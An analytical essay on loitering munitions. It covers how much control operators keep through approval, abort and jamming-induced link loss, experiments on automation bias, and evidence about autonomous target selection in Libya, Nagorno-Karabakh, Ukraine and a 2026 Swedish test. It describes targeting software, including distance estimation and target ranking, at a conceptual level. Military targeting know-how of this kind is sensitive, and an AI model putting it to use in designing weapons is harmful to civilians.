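Homing missiles are a better comparison. A radar-seeking missile may also hit a different radar from the one its crew intended, but a loitering munition has much longer to search. On the invented busy road, a search of four and a half minutes, the HARM's entire flight, would end in a wrong strike about 7% of the time and find the right target only about 6% of the time. A search of two and a half hours, the Brookings figure for the Harpy, would end in a wrong strike about 52% of the time.

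There is no sharp line between a loitering munition and a missile. If a loitering munition has five minutes to search one hillside, its user knows about as much as a missile crew does about which target it will strike, when and where. The missile is a good precedent for that sort of use, but a weak one for a search that lasts all afternoon.

Laying mines is in some ways the closest precedent. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) quotes the ICRC's observation that with an autonomous weapon it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike". This is also true of a mine, and the person who lays it knows neither who will set it off nor when.

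A soldier who lays a mine knows where it is to within a metre, which makes it possible to keep people away. Moyes cites international rules that allow certain landmines only in areas that an army has marked, fenced and guarded. These measures often fail because fences fall down and soldiers flee, and they would be even harder to apply to a loitering munition's search area of a hundred square kilometres with roads running through it. Mines are also an odd precedent for defending these munitions, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they kill people nobody meant to kill.

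Supporters of loitering munitions argue that waiting over an area allows more care than shelling it. Bode and Watts quote an earlier study by Dan Gettinger and Holland Michel, which suggested that loitering may make soldiers better able to tell combatants from civilians than mortars, rockets and small missiles do. This is plausible when an operator is watching, because she can study a house for twenty minutes and call off the attack if children come out, whereas a mortar crew cannot stop a bomb after firing it.

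When the munition selects its own target, nobody uses the same twenty minutes to look more carefully, and more civilian vehicles have time to drive past and match the profile. Bode and Watts reply to the claim in a similar way, arguing that with such weapons the targeting decision is more general and it is uncertain where the strike will fall. The benefits that Gettinger and Holland Michel describe depend largely on an operator who uses the time to look, so a munition without one may not provide them.

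Even then, one small warhead that hits the wrong car might kill fewer people than forty shells on the same road. If the army would otherwise have shelled the road, delegated targeting may spare some civilians, but if it would have waited or put an operator on the video feed, delegated targeting probably puts more of them at risk. Makers' promises of "pinpoint strikes" in cities do not settle whether civilians are safer, because an accurate munition can still hit the wrong car.

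## Supervision after launch: approval, abort and lost links

A radio link and a video feed can provide much of the information the user lacked at launch. Suppose a munition finds a match and must wait while an operator looks at the object on a screen. If she approves the strike, she knows which object the munition is about to hit, where the object is and roughly when the munition will hit it. If she refuses, the munition goes on searching.

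How much this helps depends on how many false matches she refuses. On the invented busy road, 53% of strikes were wrong when nobody checked the matches. If she refused nine in ten false matches and approved all the correct ones, that would fall to 10%, the same improvement as removing nine tenths of the civilian traffic. If she refused only half of the false matches, 36% of strikes would still be wrong. If she approved everything, her army could truthfully say that a person had authorised every strike, but 53% of strikes would still be wrong.

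### What real approval requires

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that people need control at the point of use, including during the attack, and that earlier decisions, such as how to program the weapon, cannot replace it. She adds that weapons may have to work at human speed, and that users must understand both the weapon and the place where they are using it. For a loitering munition, control depends on what the operator can see, how much time they have, what they know about the software's mistakes and whether they can still stop the strike.

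The operator has to see the target and what is around it. A close-up may show that a lorry is military but leave out the school next to it, while a wider picture may include the school but make the lorry too small to identify. The Harpy has no camera, so it provides neither view.

How long the operator can look depends partly on the target. If it is a parked radar, the munition can circle while she studies the picture or asks a colleague. But Bode and Watts quote IAI officials who describe the Mini Harpy as a weapon for fast-moving targets that appear for only a few seconds at a time. If she waits to look again at one of those, she will probably lose it.

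The operator also needs to know which mistakes the software makes. An overall accuracy figure such as 95% doesn't help her decide which proposed targets to doubt, but if she knows that the software mistakes a particular civilian lorry for a military one, she can look for the differences.

Finally, an abort only helps if the munition can pull out before impact. Suppose a dive lasts ten seconds. The picture reaches the operator half a second late, she takes two seconds to notice a child and press the button, and the munition takes two more to pull out. She cannot save anyone who appears in the last four and a half seconds, so an abort button does not replace a careful look before the dive.

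Militaries also classify supervision by what happens if the operator does nothing. The operator is "in the loop" if the weapon needs her approval to strike, and "on the loop" if it will strike unless she intervenes.

### When the link fails

According to Bode and Watts, IAI advertises a communication range of 200 kilometres for the Harpy. A munition that can fly for nine hours can go well beyond that, and hills may block the signal at a much shorter distance. An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Armies have good reason to put jammers near what they most want to protect, so an operator may well lose the link just as the munition reaches a target worth attacking.

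Designers have to decide in advance what the munition will do if it loses its link to the operator. It might give up the attack and circle, land or crash. This is the safest choice for civilians near the target, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. The munition might instead continue towards a target the operator has already picked, as early versions of the Switchblade 600 could. A person has still chosen the target, but nobody can call off the strike if an ambulance stops beside it.

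A third possibility is that the munition goes on to find and strike a target by itself. An enemy soldier who turned on a jammer would then switch the munition from supervised to delegated targeting. The user would have to judge before launch whether she could accept an unsupervised search, even if she expected a video feed throughout.

Link loss gives armies a strong motive to delegate the decision to strike to the munition. A munition that cannot strike without approval may be useless where jamming is heavy, but one with its own target-recognition software does not need the link. AeroVironment officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", and Bode and Watts cite suggestions that the war in Ukraine could prompt makers to change the software of existing weapons to allow such missions.

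An army can counter jamming without letting the munition choose its own target. It can relay the signal through another aircraft, use radios that keep changing frequency, or connect some short-range drones to their operators with fibre-optic cable. It can also have the operator pick a target from a distance and rely on lock-on for the last part of the flight. These methods add cost or limit range, and lock-on works only if the operator can find the target before the picture disappears. They help least with munitions that search for hidden targets far behind enemy lines, which are the ones armies would most like to send out alone.

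Jamming can also affect satellite navigation. Without another way to track its position, a munition might stray outside its search area, which the user may have chosen because there were no civilians in it. STM has a project to develop uncrewed aircraft for areas where GPS does not work.

### Ten munitions and one operator

Even with a perfect link, one person may have too much to watch. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that a single operator can "effectively control" up to ten at once in coordinated attacks. Bode and Watts fear that this would quickly overload the operator, especially when time is short, but they support this with argument and no measurements.

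One munition searching the busy road finds 1.9 matches an hour on average, so ten munitions searching similar roads would find 19, or about one every three minutes. The matches do not arrive evenly, so if the operator needs a minute to judge each one, there is about a 27% chance that another will arrive before she has finished, compared with 3% when she is watching a single munition. A coordinated attack leaves her less time because the munitions are supposed to arrive together. If all ten find matches within the same minute, she has six seconds for each.

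The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several uncrewed aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Flying is easier to share with a computer than judging targets, so an operator who can keep ten aircraft in the air may still be unable to judge a target for each of them.

Too little work can also be a problem. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes air-defence operators who have nothing useful to do for long periods and must then decide, often within a couple of seconds, whether to fire. With the French Crotale system, software handles detection and tracking, and the operator has only a limited time to override its choice of sensor. A loitering munition's operator may also watch an empty road for an hour before the first match appears. Air-defence crews may have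 to act within seconds because a missile is coming at them, but she can often wait, so a short decision window may be her army's choice.

### Experiments on deference

Even an operator with enough time may defer to the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice automation bias. In recent experiments, this bias varied widely depending on who the participants were and what they could check for themselves.

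*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a military setting. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar to the cadets in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. They then usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

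On the easier images, where participants could check all three features, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. As a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the AI had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is some evidence that operators can use information about a system's reliability if they have it.

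The study cannot establish that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI, did better in the practice rounds and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues could also test only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. The second mistake is more worrying for an operator whose munition will strike unless she stops it.

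Operators can also reject good advice from a machine. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it. Bode lists the shootdown among disasters to which problems between operators and automated systems contributed. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies, and telling operators to distrust the machine would not have saved the airliner.

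*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Its 135 participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their initial answers were right in about 72% of trials, but their final answers were right in only about 54% of the trials where the robot disagreed.

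Holbrook and colleagues stress that they were not imitating real military target identification. Their participants could not check their answers because the mark had gone, whereas a munition's operator can normally look at the target. Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to give way. The percentages are not directly comparable with those from West Point, but both experiments fit the idea that people resist a wrong suggestion more often when they can see for themselves that it is wrong. An operator with a blurred picture of a distant lorry may be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

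Other research suggests that professionals may do better than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts working in their own field, and three other studies of such experts found only weak evidence of bias. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers who had little reason to take care. Soldiers are trained and have a great deal at stake, but unlike most experts in a study, they may be tired and under fire.

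More accurate software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen two hundred correct proposals in a row will find it hard to check the next one carefully.

The options an operator has also affect how responsible she feels. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose a response. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. After a final crash the experimenters had made unavoidable, people with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

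A munition's operator who can only accept or refuse one suggested target looks rather like the participants who were given a single option. Those participants could also refuse, but across the whole experiment people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. But refusing did nothing to save the drone, whereas refusing a strike may save someone's life. The AI's advice was also accurate until the staged crash, so Faas and colleagues did not test whether people with fewer options catch fewer mistakes.

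### Measuring what the operator adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to an outcome beyond what the automation contributes. They mean causal responsibility, the difference a person actually makes, which is separate from legal or moral blame. For a weapon whose software classifies objects and whose operator has the final word, their formula is:

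Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ H(*Z*)

*Y* is whether the software classifies an object as a target, and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks it. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the classification is known. The operator's share is 0 if the classification fully determines whether the weapon attacks, and 1 if it gives no information about what she will do.

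Suppose the software examines 100 objects and marks 20 as targets, one of them wrongly. The operator approves 19 of the 20 and never attacks an unmarked object. The weapon attacks 19 of the 100 objects, which gives H(*Z*) = 0.701. No uncertainty remains about the 80 unmarked objects. She approves 95% of the 20 marked ones, a rate with an entropy of 0.286, so H(*Z*|*Y*) = 0.2 × 0.286 = 0.057. Her share is 0.057 ÷ 0.701, or about 8%.

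The table compares her with other operators who receive the same 20 proposals.

| What the operator does | Her share | Wrong strikes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 20 | 0% | 1 |
| Refuses one at random | 8% | 0.95 |
| Refuses only the false match | 8% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each | 43% | 0.5 |

The formula measures how much the operator changes what the weapon does, not whether she improves it. An operator who refuses one proposal at random therefore gets the same score as one who refuses the only mistaken proposal, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin scores far higher than either. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their own calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the software is. But an army that used the score to check real operators could easily mistake an erratic operator for a conscientious one.

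The model is more useful for showing when even a sensible operator will add little. In Douer and Meyer's example, her share falls below 20% when the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and close to zero when it is more than three times as good. Her share rises again if she and the software's designers weigh mistakes very differently. For example, an operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed has reason to overrule even excellent software.

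The calculation also assumes that the operator and the software have independent information. That may be roughly true of a Mini Harpy when its receiver detects a radar and the operator checks the target by camera. It is a poor assumption when the software and the operator rely on the same video, because a decoy or a bad angle could mislead both. In that case, a second sensor may improve the operator's judgment more than another approval button would.

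Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. They also find that an operator can have the same share of responsibility whether she must approve a strike (in the loop) or can abort it (on the loop), but their model ignores time. When she has six seconds to decide, or no link at all, it matters greatly whether the weapon waits or strikes if it receives no command.

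### Nominal control

Bode and Watts argue that human control over individual targets may become "more nominal than meaningful". An operator may still approve each strike after sensors and software have found the target, but have too little time, information or understanding of the system to challenge the choice. Bode adds that states have gradually accepted a smaller role for operators over decades of building and using such systems, without anyone planning it, and that each accepted practice helps to define what counts as enough control.

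A defender of current practice could reply that outsiders mostly see brochures. Armies also have training courses, rules about who may approve a strike, and orders that forbid certain modes in certain places, much of it secret. The ICRC's account of operators watching almost all autonomous weapons in real time supports this reply, and the West Point results at least suggest that future officers need not be gullible. Bode and Watts urge states to keep "the current standard of real-time, direct human assessment", which implies that such a standard exists and is worth keeping.

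The reply is a good reason not to assume that operators today approve whatever they see. It is less reassuring about weapons that can already strike without approval, because an army losing munitions to jamming could change its orders quickly and without announcing it. Outsiders also cannot check how well secret training works.

Bode and Watts ask states to publish more about how they train operators. Armies could also test operators directly by slipping known false matches into exercises and counting how many they refuse. The tests could compare results with a clear picture and a poor one, and with one munition to watch and with ten.

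## Reported uses, and what can be established about them

Armies have used loitering munitions in several recent wars, and journalists have reported more than once that a munition chose its own target. Such a report can be wrong even if nobody was steering the munition when it hit, because an operator may have picked the target earlier and locked the munition onto it. Confirming the report requires evidence of whether the operator or the munition chose the target.

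### Libya, 2020

In early summer 2021, news outlets around the world reported that an autonomous drone had hunted people in Libya the year before. The story came from one paragraph in a 548-page report by the United Nations panel of experts that investigates breaches of the arms embargo on Libya (United Nations, 2021, S/2021/229).

On March 27, 2020, the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, which had Turkish support, announced an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In paragraph 63, the panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator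 and munition, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

This wording is ambiguous. The "or" means that reusable drones with remote crews could have carried out all the strikes on the convoys, although in the next paragraph the panel wrote that both kinds of weapon harassed the retreating troops. "Remotely engaged" would normally describe an attack by an operator at a distance. A munition that does not require a data link may still have one. Without one, it might be flying to coordinates a person entered or following a target a person picked. Only "find" clearly suggests that the munition searched for its target itself.

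The panel also left out most of what an investigator would want to know. The passage gives no date, place or number of victims for any strike by a Kargu-2, and March 27 is the date of the government's announcement. It describes jamming only by the government's side. Jamming by Haftar's forces would have been the obvious reason to operate the government's munitions without a link.

Within weeks, the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the law-of-war centre at West Point, called the episode a "possible use" and pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone. An article in *The Verge*, which the ICRC reprints in its casebook, made the same point about deaths but also said that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks. The panel's report had used "casualties" for destroyed Pantsir S-1 air-defence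 systems, but the article applied the word to troops.

It is hard to judge how the panel knew what it reported. The footnote to the whole passage on how the fighting changed cites confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Readers cannot tell which of these sources supports the sentence about autonomy. This matters because a confidential military source might have known exactly how soldiers had set up the munitions, while a social media commentator probably would not have.

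The same experts were much more exact about shipping. They recorded to the minute when the cargo ship *Cirkin* reached the Libyan port of Misrata, and they graded each suspected breach of the embargo at sea as confirmed or highly probable. They did not grade the claim about autonomy in this way. They also complained that Turkey had not answered their questions about arms supplies, or had answered without detail, so they are unlikely to have seen a Kargu-2's settings or flight records.

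Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the Kargu-2's maker, denied the claim. But STM had once advertised an autonomous mode, and KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, said the weapon could be operated autonomously or manually. STM also had a commercial reason to reassure customers who did not want to be seen buying an autonomous weapon. Its denial concerns the weapon's design, and STM would not necessarily know how a customer used the weapon in a particular battle.

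The UN panel's report is good evidence that Turkey's allies had the Kargu-2 and that some well-informed people believed it could find and attack targets by itself. Nobody outside the armed forces involved has established that it did so. Few people noticed that the report also has an infographic on the Harpy, in its annexes on equipment for the government's side. The Harpy can certainly select its own targets. If anyone launched one in Libya, it may be more likely than the Kargu-2 to have chosen its own target there.

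### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Loitering munitions played a much larger part in the six-week war of autumn 2020, in which Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan launched Israeli munitions, including the Harop and the SkyStriker, alongside Turkish armed drones. Its defence ministry published many videos of strikes on tanks, artillery and air-defence vehicles. Few dispute that Azerbaijan used these weapons widely and that they worked.

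Unlike in Libya, no international body has pointed to a strike in this war in which a munition chose its own target, so there is no specific accusation to deny. Some commentators later described the war as a preview of autonomous warfare, but the case that munitions chose their own targets rests mostly on what the weapons might be able to do.

The makers of the Harop and the SkyStriker advertise them as weapons whose operators pick the target, which suggests that people usually chose the targets. Azerbaijan also flew old pilotless An-2 biplanes towards Armenian positions to provoke air-defence crews into revealing themselves, which may be how the Azerbaijani operators knew where to look.

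The videos are weaker evidence than they seem. If the picture comes from the munition's own camera, the radio link was working for at least part of the dive and somebody could have been watching. But the clip often begins with the target already centred in the frame, so a viewer cannot tell whether the operator found it, approved the software's suggestion or merely watched. The ministry also chose which clips to release, and it had no reason to publish one in which the link failed or the munition hit the wrong lorry.

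Operators probably picked most of the targets in this war. That conclusion is based on brochures and the existence of a video link. There is almost no public evidence of how Azerbaijani crews set up their munitions.

### Ukraine since 2022

The best-known loitering munitions of the war in Ukraine began as weapons whose operators chose the targets. The United States sent Ukraine the Switchblade 300 in 2022, and Russia has used the Lancet in large numbers against artillery and vehicles, typically after a separate reconnaissance drone has found them. Some Lancet footage shows a box around the target and the English words "target locked". The footage would look the same whether a person or a program had first drawn the box.

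Jamming has since given both armies a reason to put more software on their drones. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete their task after Russian jamming cuts the link, citing Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th "Raid" drone regiment. Such a drone may only be using lock-on, which means following a vehicle that its pilot selected, perhaps half a minute earlier. Much of the reporting on "AI drones" probably describes lock-on.

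The Ukrainian vocabulary adds to the confusion. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an October article in which Maksym Savanevskyi explains the technology, uses a word that roughly means bringing a drone onto its target at the end of its flight. The word describes when the software takes over but not who chose the target.

Other accounts come closer to selection. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces is headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), but it also quotes someone enthusing that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away and put a small square on it when "you" may not see it at all. In that description, a person is still looking at a screen. The software finds the target first, so it does more than it would with lock-on, but the pilot may still have to accept the square. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного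 зв’язку* likewise reported in September 2026 that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Savanevskyi's article also discusses dummy targets, which could help show whether a pilot or software chose the target. Under lock-on, a plywood howitzer works only if the pilot mistakes it for a real one, because the software just tracks what the pilot picked. If the munition selects its own target, a dummy works whenever the software misidentifies it, even if a pilot would not. Russian or Ukrainian drones diving on dummies that no pilot would take for real would therefore be evidence that software had picked them, though weak evidence, since pilots with a poor picture also make bad choices.

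The V2U is the Russian weapon most often cited as able to select its own targets, a claim that comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its intelligence services can take apart drones that crash on their side of the front, which the UN panel could not do with munitions in Turkish or Libyan hands. The claim is about what the V2U can do, and doesn't establish how many have selected their own targets or what those targets were.

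The strongest claim about a particular strike dates from August 2026. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reported for the English-language Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press on an attack that the outlet classed as a strike on civilians. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition on board. They also found unencrypted object-recognition software, so they could read the code that specified what the drone should look for.

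This is much better evidence than a confidential source or a brochure, because the investigators had the weapon itself. How much it proves depends on which parts of the code they had. A list of objects the software could recognise would reveal the target profile, but not whether the drone chose its own target, pointed out objects to a pilot, or tracked an object the pilot had chosen. To establish that, the investigators would need the code that runs after a match, which determines whether the program waits for a command and what it does if none arrives. If that code starts the dive without waiting for a command, and no other setting could have changed that, the headline is right.

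The code could also show what kind of error, if any, the drone made. If its list contained only military vehicles, the three deaths may have followed from a false match. If the list contained cars or people, the software may have found what it was programmed to find, and the fault would lie in the target profile. The difference affects whom an investigator would want to question.

The Katola report is therefore the best public case so far that a munition chose the target of a fatal strike in war, but only one side put it together. Ukrainian officials have an interest in showing that Russian weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* acknowledges that Ukraine is itself pushing battlefield AI to counter Russia. Ukraine may still be right, and it has evidence that outside specialists could check if it gave them the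 files.

Most reporting from 2026 still describes drones that help a pilot find or track a target, and only a few accounts describe drones that choose targets without a pilot. The battlefield incentives to automate targeting are real, however, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that they will "completely push aside human targeting".

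### A test in Sweden

A drone selected and struck its own target at a test range in Sweden in January 2026, according to press accounts from September. Amir (2026) reported in TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, people defined the mission and launched the drone. It then detected several objects on snow-covered ground, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene.

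The drone was not a loitering munition, because it dropped its weapon instead of diving into the target. But as with loitering munitions that choose their own targets, people chose the area and the kinds of target, and software chose the vehicle. InternetUA notes that this was not new in principle, because the Harpy has been able to choose which radars to attack since the 1990s. The new part was that a small company did it with a camera and a cheap computer.

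The company is Scaleout, which grew out of Uppsala University and had 15 employees in 2025, according to the university. It is "NATO-backed" in the sense that, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), NATO's innovation accelerator, a programme for young companies, selected it in February 2025. That does not mean NATO ordered the strike test. Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) names FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, and the arms company BAE Systems Bofors beside its offer of "autonomous intelligence in denied environments", meaning places where an enemy blocks communication.

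Scaleout's engineering article *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026) explains how the software works. The drone carried a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same family of computers as the one in the Russian wreckage. A small recognition program examined about 30 camera frames a second, taking about 30 milliseconds for each. At roughly 20 metres a second, the drone flew about 60 centimetres while the program processed each frame.

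For each object, the program recorded its type, its place in the picture, the time and a confidence score. The drone then had to work out where the object was on the ground. It had no distance sensor, so it used the fact that things look smaller when they are further away:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

Suppose the focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels and the software identifies an object as a missile launcher, which it lists as 3 metres high. If the object takes up 30 pixels in height, the software calculates its distance as 1,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = 100 metres. But the height used in this calculation depends on the type of object identified. If the object is really a car 1.5 metres high, it is only 50 metres away. A false match can therefore also give the wrong location for the object. This would matter a good deal if the software used the same estimate to check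 whether a target lay inside the area on a human-drawn map.

Scaleout reports that single estimates were off by 0.5% to 5%, and that an average weighted by confidence came within one or two metres of the true position. Those figures are for targets the program had been trained to recognise (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), not for the car in the example.

The drone's software then gave every detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people can set for each mission, and passed on the highest-scoring one as the target. It kept updating the ranking, so a more valuable vehicle that came into view could replace the first choice "without operator intervention".

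This ranking adds a step that the Harpy's rule doesn't have, and small changes to it can affect which target the drone chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score combines an object's military value with the program's confidence in identifying it. A command vehicle has a value of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5, and a radar vehicle has 0.7 and 0.95. If both factors count equally, the radar vehicle scores higher, at 0.83 to 0.70. If value counts for 80% of the score, the command vehicle scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.75, although its identification is much less certain. A user who sets the weights therefore expresses a preference between targets without knowing which of them the drone will see, and also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much doubt to accept.

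Finally, the drone flew towards the chosen vehicle. If it lost sight of it in fog or behind cover, it went to the vehicle's last known position and searched again. When it detected the vehicle again with enough confidence, it steered towards it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second.

Scaleout's article and the press accounts differ in some details and may describe different flights. Scaleout calls the drone an Airolit S1, whereas InternetUA calls it BAE Systems' ALMA. The armoured engineering vehicle is not among the three target types in Scaleout's article, though it may have stood in for one of them. Scaleout calls the event a "strike demonstration" but describes only the pursuit, not a hit. InternetUA notes that BAE's own press release on the three-day event in Karlskoga, which about 20 companies attended, did not mention a hit either.

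They also seem to disagree about the radio link. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) refers to "zero external comms", while InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout. Both can be true if the drone did not need the link and the company kept it open so that the standby pilot could take over. The test would then have been supervised "on the loop", meaning that the drone strikes unless somebody stops it.

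There is no good reason to doubt that the software chose the vehicle, since the developer explains how it does so and nobody involved has denied it. The test shows less about how the software would perform in war, because the organisers controlled what was on the range, and the hard part of leaving targeting to software is dealing with traffic that nobody has arranged. Scaleout reports that fog and pale, snowy ground made recognition harder for its program, but a test on a closed range cannot show how often the program would select a school bus as a target.

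### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The Swedish case is clear because the people who ran the test wanted to talk about it. An army at war usually does not, and what it leaves on the ground gives investigators little evidence. Finding out who or what picked a target is much harder than identifying a bomb, and even that is not always possible. In its Libya report, the United Nations panel could not identify the type of explosive that hit Qasr Bin Ghashir in June 2020, killing 17 civilians, because its images were not sharp enough.

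A loitering munition destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. The pieces that survive may identify the model, but many models can work in more than one way. Scaleout designed its software so that an army can use it for reconnaissance alone or for an attack, at different levels of autonomy depending on the mission and the rules the soldiers must follow. Wreckage from a strike that a person approved could contain the same camera, computer and program as wreckage from one that nobody approved, because the two strikes might differ by only one setting.

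Finding recognition software is weak evidence that a munition chose its own target, because lock-on strikes can use it too. Suppose an investigator thinks that a certain munition chooses its own target in one in five strikes and uses lock-on in the rest. If every self-chosen strike needs recognition software and 80% of lock-on strikes also use it, finding the software raises the chance that the munition chose its own target only from 20% to 24% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)). Finding a readable instruction to dive without waiting for approval would raise that chance far more.

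Witnesses cannot help much either, because a drone circles in the same way whether its operator is still deciding or it has found no match. Radio monitoring is more promising. If specialists record no signals between a munition and its operator, the munition may have chosen its own target. But they may have missed a weak or brief transmission, and a pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable without any radio signals. A munition without a link can also hit a building because somebody entered the building's coordinates before launch.

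The best evidence is a record of what the software detected, what it proposed and what commands it received. Scaleout's drone stores its detections in a small database on board and copies them to the ground station and other drones whenever there is a link. A copy can survive the explosion, but the army that launched the drone holds it. An investigator would also need the exact version of the program the drone was running. Scaleout offers to retrain its recognition programs on what units encounter in the field and send updates to whole swarms, so the version an army hands over a month later may no longer make the same mistakes.

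Armies and manufacturers also have reasons to misdescribe what happened. A company may exaggerate its weapon's autonomy to investors and play it down after a scandal. An army that has killed civilians might insist that an operator was in charge, to avoid the accusation that it let a weapon choose its own targets, or it might blame the software to protect the operator. Neither claim is strong evidence without a record of the strike.

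The Ukrainian investigators' findings in August 2026 were an exception. The investigators could read the drone's code because nobody had encrypted it, an oversight the Russian developers can correct in the next version.

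## The duty to verify a target that has not yet been found

People must check that a target is lawful before they attack it. A user who launches a munition that will choose its own target has no particular object to check yet. Lawyers disagree about how much of the checking the user can finish before launch, and whether the munition may do the rest.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or ..." to "do everything feasible to verify" that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also verify that no other rule in the treaty forbids the attack.

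### Who has to check, and how hard they must try

When states negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now take a wider view, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Britain's military manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, the duty binds a user who chooses a munition's search area and target profile, and an operator who can refuse a strike. It probably does not bind a technician who only enters settings that someone else ordered.

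By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, where the Switchblade was developed, had signed but not ratified it. Israel, where the Harpy was developed, and Turkey, where the Kargu-2 was developed, had not signed. The armed forces of all three countries still have to verify targets, because the duty is also customary law, but arguments that depend on the treaty's exact wording carry less weight against them.

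The ICRC's 1973 draft offered negotiators two versions of the duty. Planners either "shall ensure" that their targets are military objectives or "shall take all reasonable steps" to ensure it. The British delegate objected that the first version would create an unrealistic, absolute obligation. The Belgian delegate explained that the duty concerned the means people use, not the result they achieve, and the negotiators eventually compromised on "everything feasible". A user who checks properly has therefore not necessarily broken this rule if the weapon still hits a school bus, but one who launches on a hunch may well have broken it even if the weapon happens to destroy a tank.

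What is feasible depends partly on what an army has. Under New Zealand's manual, commanders are to consider which reconnaissance aircraft are available, how complete their information already is, and how much danger their troops would face in collecting more. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that an army need not own the most advanced equipment but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. If a camera drone is available, the user should probably send it over the search area first.

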